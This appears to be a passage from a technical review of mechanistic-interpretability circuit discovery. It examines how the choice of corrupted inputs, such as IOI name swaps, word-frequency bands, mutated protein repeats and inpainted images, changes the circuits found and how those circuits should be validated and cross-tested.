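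The Katie version also has drawbacks. It adds a third name to the prompt, so a part that only detects a new candidate will also differ between the runs. It also gives the mask a weaker training signal. In the earlier example, the KL divergence was 0.37 when the answer was lost and 1.76 when it was reversed. The same sparsity penalty is therefore almost five times as large relative to the task loss when the answer is only lost, which tends to make the circuit smaller. Circuit size alone doesn't show which corruption exposed more of the mechanism.

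Zhang and Nanda did not test the Katie version, but they compared versions like the other two. When they changed only the second mention of the giver, they detected at most one of the three main heads that copy the right name. When they replaced the first two names and left the giver alone, they detected all three using the logit difference, along with the two "negative" heads, but no longer detected the heads that signal which name to avoid.

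Which parts of the model can restore the correct answer depends on the names in the corrupted prompt. Researchers took activations from the clean prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", put them into the corrupted run, and measured whether Mary's score recovered. If the corrupted prompt has Mary give the drink instead, restoring the signal to avoid John redirects the copying heads to the first name, which is still Mary. If the corrupted prompt replaces Mary and John with Alice and Bob, the same signal directs the heads to Alice, so only a part that already carries Mary's identity can restore Mary's score.

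The comparison also weakens one of their arguments against noise. In a clean run, the copying heads give the right name 58% of their attention. With noise, they give 26% to the right name and 21% to the other, which Zhang and Nanda take as a sign that noise disrupts the heads. But any corruption that removes the repetition should produce an almost even split, probably including the Katie version. Their other evidence is stronger. Restoring the heads that signal which name to avoid brought back the whole logit difference when a token had been replaced, but only 49% of it when noise had been added.

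### Different words for the same task

The two corruptions produced different circuits in the invented model because they changed different things. Circuits can also differ when the kind of corruption stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, after which the model should predict the target. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the repeated five, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

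They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. In four conditions, the clean and corrupted versions of each prompt used words from a single band. A fifth condition mixed the bands in proportion to natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Overlap is again the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges in the two combined. Accuracy is the share of predictions a circuit gets right when all edges outside it carry corrupted values.

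| Model | Edges kept | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, same condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency has a small but statistically reliable effect on which edges ACDC keeps. Repeating the search with new words from the same frequency band changes the edges much more. In the 1.4B model, two circuits found with words from the same band share fewer than 40% of their combined edges, yet circuits work almost as well on words from other bands as on words from their own.

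Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the different circuits implement one mechanism. In every model above 70M parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost the full accuracy. The heads known to do this kind of copying, which attend to the previous word or copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, were mostly in the part shared by all conditions. Edges found in only one condition were unstable, with 87% to 93% of them appearing in just one of the three runs.

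They also swapped the activations at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the models with more than 70M parameters, the output followed the inserted activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

A negative result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to find a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. In six models that used different parts for the two rules, the same procedure found differences in both the circuits and their performance. A smaller study of grammatical agreement in the Pythia models gave much the same result as the copying task.

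The paper starts with the edges found in all five conditions, adds the edges "specific" to one band, and finds that they help the other bands 81% to 97% as much as their own. It defines specific edges as those found in only one condition, but the test seems to have included every edge in that band's circuit outside the shared core. The gain from the added edges equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper reports elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. Many of the edges outside the core also belong to other bands' circuits, so they would be expected to help there. The accuracies in the table don't have this problem because they come from complete circuits.

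The averages also obscure how much accuracy a circuit found on easy prompts can lose on harder ones. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the common bands scored only 71.7% on the rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the search kept more edges for rare words.

Circuits did slightly better on their own band, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this a by-product of using corrupted values, because the advantage disappeared with zeros and was not statistically significant with averages. Neither result is convincing evidence for this. With zeros, the three largest models failed almost completely, leaving hardly any accuracy to compare. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, though the measurements were noisier.

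A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strictly it is tested. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every node in the circuit, including edges the search removed. Testing this way raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 to 85 percentage points. Two circuits with the same nodes but different edges would get the same result in such a test.

These results are evidence only about the words in the prompts, because the corruption did the same thing in every condition. The study does not show that circuits from the Mary and Katie versions of the IOI prompt would be interchangeable, and in the invented model they are not.

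### Corrupted proteins and images

Outside language, the experimenter has to decide what counts as a small change. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, which read a protein as a sequence of letters, one for each amino acid. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations. The researchers hid one letter in one copy, and the model had to recover it using the other copy.

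To corrupt a sequence, they replaced every letter in the intact copy with the amino acid most likely to replace it in evolution, according to the standard BLOSUM62 table. In their example, the copy with the hidden letter reads RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG. The intact copy, KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG, becomes RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA. All 16 letters change, so the model can no longer copy the missing V.

The corrupted copy still has much of the original's chemical character. Valine (V) and isoleucine (I), for example, are similar and often replace each other, so a neuron that responds equally to both will get a low score. Even so, many of the neurons that Pomerants and colleagues found important respond to groups of interchangeable amino acids. These neurons may be more important than their scores indicate.

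Circuits for exact repeats needed about 14% of the model's heads and MLPs to reach 85% faithfulness, and circuits for repeats with mutations needed about 17%. The circuit for mutated repeats also worked on exact ones, but the circuit for exact repeats did not fully work on mutated ones. Both used the same corruption method, so the difference comes from the task. As with rare and common words, the harder inputs led to a larger circuit that also worked on the easier ones.

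An image has no words to swap, and an object in it usually covers many of the patches that a vision transformer turns into vectors. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) therefore removes the whole object. One program marks the object's outline, and another fills the gap with plausible background. The clean image might show a zebra on grassland, and the corrupted one only the grassland. The method then removes connections one at a time, much as ACDC does, as long as the model still scores the right class above the others.

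Alignment is simple here because both images have the same grid of patches. However, both images also have the same background, so comparing them doesn't reveal its effect. If the model recognises zebras partly by the grass around them, the parts that detect grass can drop out of the circuit. The circuit then explains how the model recognises the animal, but not why it might fail to recognise a zebra indoors.

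Żukowska and colleagues also used a pair of images that show the same object, with a written word added to one of them. In a typographic attack, the added word makes the model name the word's object instead of the one in the picture. Because the two images differ only in the word, the pair isolates how the model reads it. For each part of the word-reading circuit, the researchers averaged the difference between the two runs and subtracted that direction to counter the attack. The same photograph could thus give one circuit for seeing a zebra and another for reading a label, depending on which image it is paired with.

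In GPT-2, activations before the first changed token are identical in both runs, so swapping them between runs can't reveal what those positions contribute. In the ESM protein models and vision transformers, every position can receive information from every other. A change can therefore affect activations everywhere, so the pair doesn't automatically hide the role of whole positions.

### Checking a pair before training

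CircuitKIT, a software library from Seth and colleagues, automates some checks on pairs and can write corrupted prompts. Three of its main strategies are meant to change the answer. They replace a named entity with another of the same type, replace a word with another of the same part of speech, or reverse who does what to whom. Two others keep the answer the same by rewording the prompt or adding an irrelevant sentence, and are for testing a known circuit. Researchers looking for what determines the answer can learn little from a pair in which it stays the same.

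The two prompts need the same number of tokens, with the changed words in the same places. If one name takes two tokens and the other takes one, every later position is off by one, and the method compares the activation at "gave" with the one at "a". By default, CircuitKIT discards such pairs when it has a tokenizer to check them. It can instead pad the corrupted prompt with neutral tokens. Discarding pairs is safer but changes the sample. Common names are more likely to be single tokens, so the remaining prompts may be easier than the original set.

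A corrupted prompt that looks different to a person may not change the model's output, so it helps to run the model on both prompts first. CircuitKIT checks that the model usually gets the clean prompt right, that the logit difference gives a usable signal and that the answer is a single token. It also looks for duplicates and unbalanced answers. Faithfulness scores divide by the change in logit difference between the two prompts, so a small change can distort them. Suppose the logit difference is 1.0 on the clean prompt and 0.9 on the corrupted one. A circuit that reaches 1.1, only 0.1 above the full model, would score 2, while the full model scores 1. Seth and colleagues report no score when the gap is too small.

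No automatic check can guarantee that the clean and corrupted prompts differ in only one feature. CircuitKIT can measure how far the meaning of a prompt has shifted, but the experimenter can't tell from a single distance which features changed. They have to list the changes themselves and decide whether the circuit is supposed to cover all of them.

The final test needs prompts that played no part in the search. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) is a good example. It trains a small add-on to the model so that a behaviour needs fewer connections, using 2,000 pairs for training, 2,000 for choosing a circuit and 1,000 for a single final test. On that test, 91 of 96 circuits stayed within the permitted loss of accuracy, and the other five narrowly exceeded it.

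New examples can share a template with the examples used to find the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which different IOI templates led to systematically different circuits, even in the same model. Testing a circuit on templates left out of the search is therefore stricter than testing it only on new names.

### Testing a circuit under another corruption

CircuitKIT also tests a finished circuit with different corruptions. For each new corruption c, Seth and colleagues divide the circuit's score by its score on the original pairs:

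$$r_c = \frac{y^{(c)}_{\text{circuit}}}{y^{(0)}_{\text{circuit}}}$$

A value near 1 is meant to show that the circuit is robust. But if y is a raw logit difference, as the paper's notation implies, the ratio can differ from 1 just because the fully corrupted runs have different logit differences. Suppose the full model favours Mary by 4 logits, while the fully corrupted run favours John by 4 in the Mary version and neither name in the Katie version. A circuit that recovers 80% of the gap between the corrupted run and the full model scores −4 + 0.8 × 8 = 2.4 in the first case and 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 in the second. The ratio is 1.33, although the circuit recovers the same share both times. It is better to normalise the score for each corruption, as MIB does, so that the fully corrupted run scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

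Here are those scores for the two circuits from the invented model, where the Mary version led to a circuit with only p and the Katie version to one with both r and p:

| Circuit found with | Tested with the Mary version | Tested with the Katie version |
|---|---|---|
| Mary version | 1 | 0 |
| Katie version | 1 | 1 |

Each circuit would score perfectly if tested only on the kind of pair used to find it. The cross-test shows that the first circuit relies on a repetition signal from outside the circuit, which the Mary version happens to supply. Researchers could use the extra corrupted prompts in MIB's dataset to run such a test on real models without writing new pairs.

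A circuit can score low in a cross-test and still explain what it was meant to explain. Both circuits would fail if Alice and Bob replaced the first two names, because neither includes the parts that store Mary's name at its first mention. Those parts don't belong in a circuit meant to explain how the model decides which name to avoid, but a circuit meant to explain how the model comes to say "Mary" is incomplete without them.
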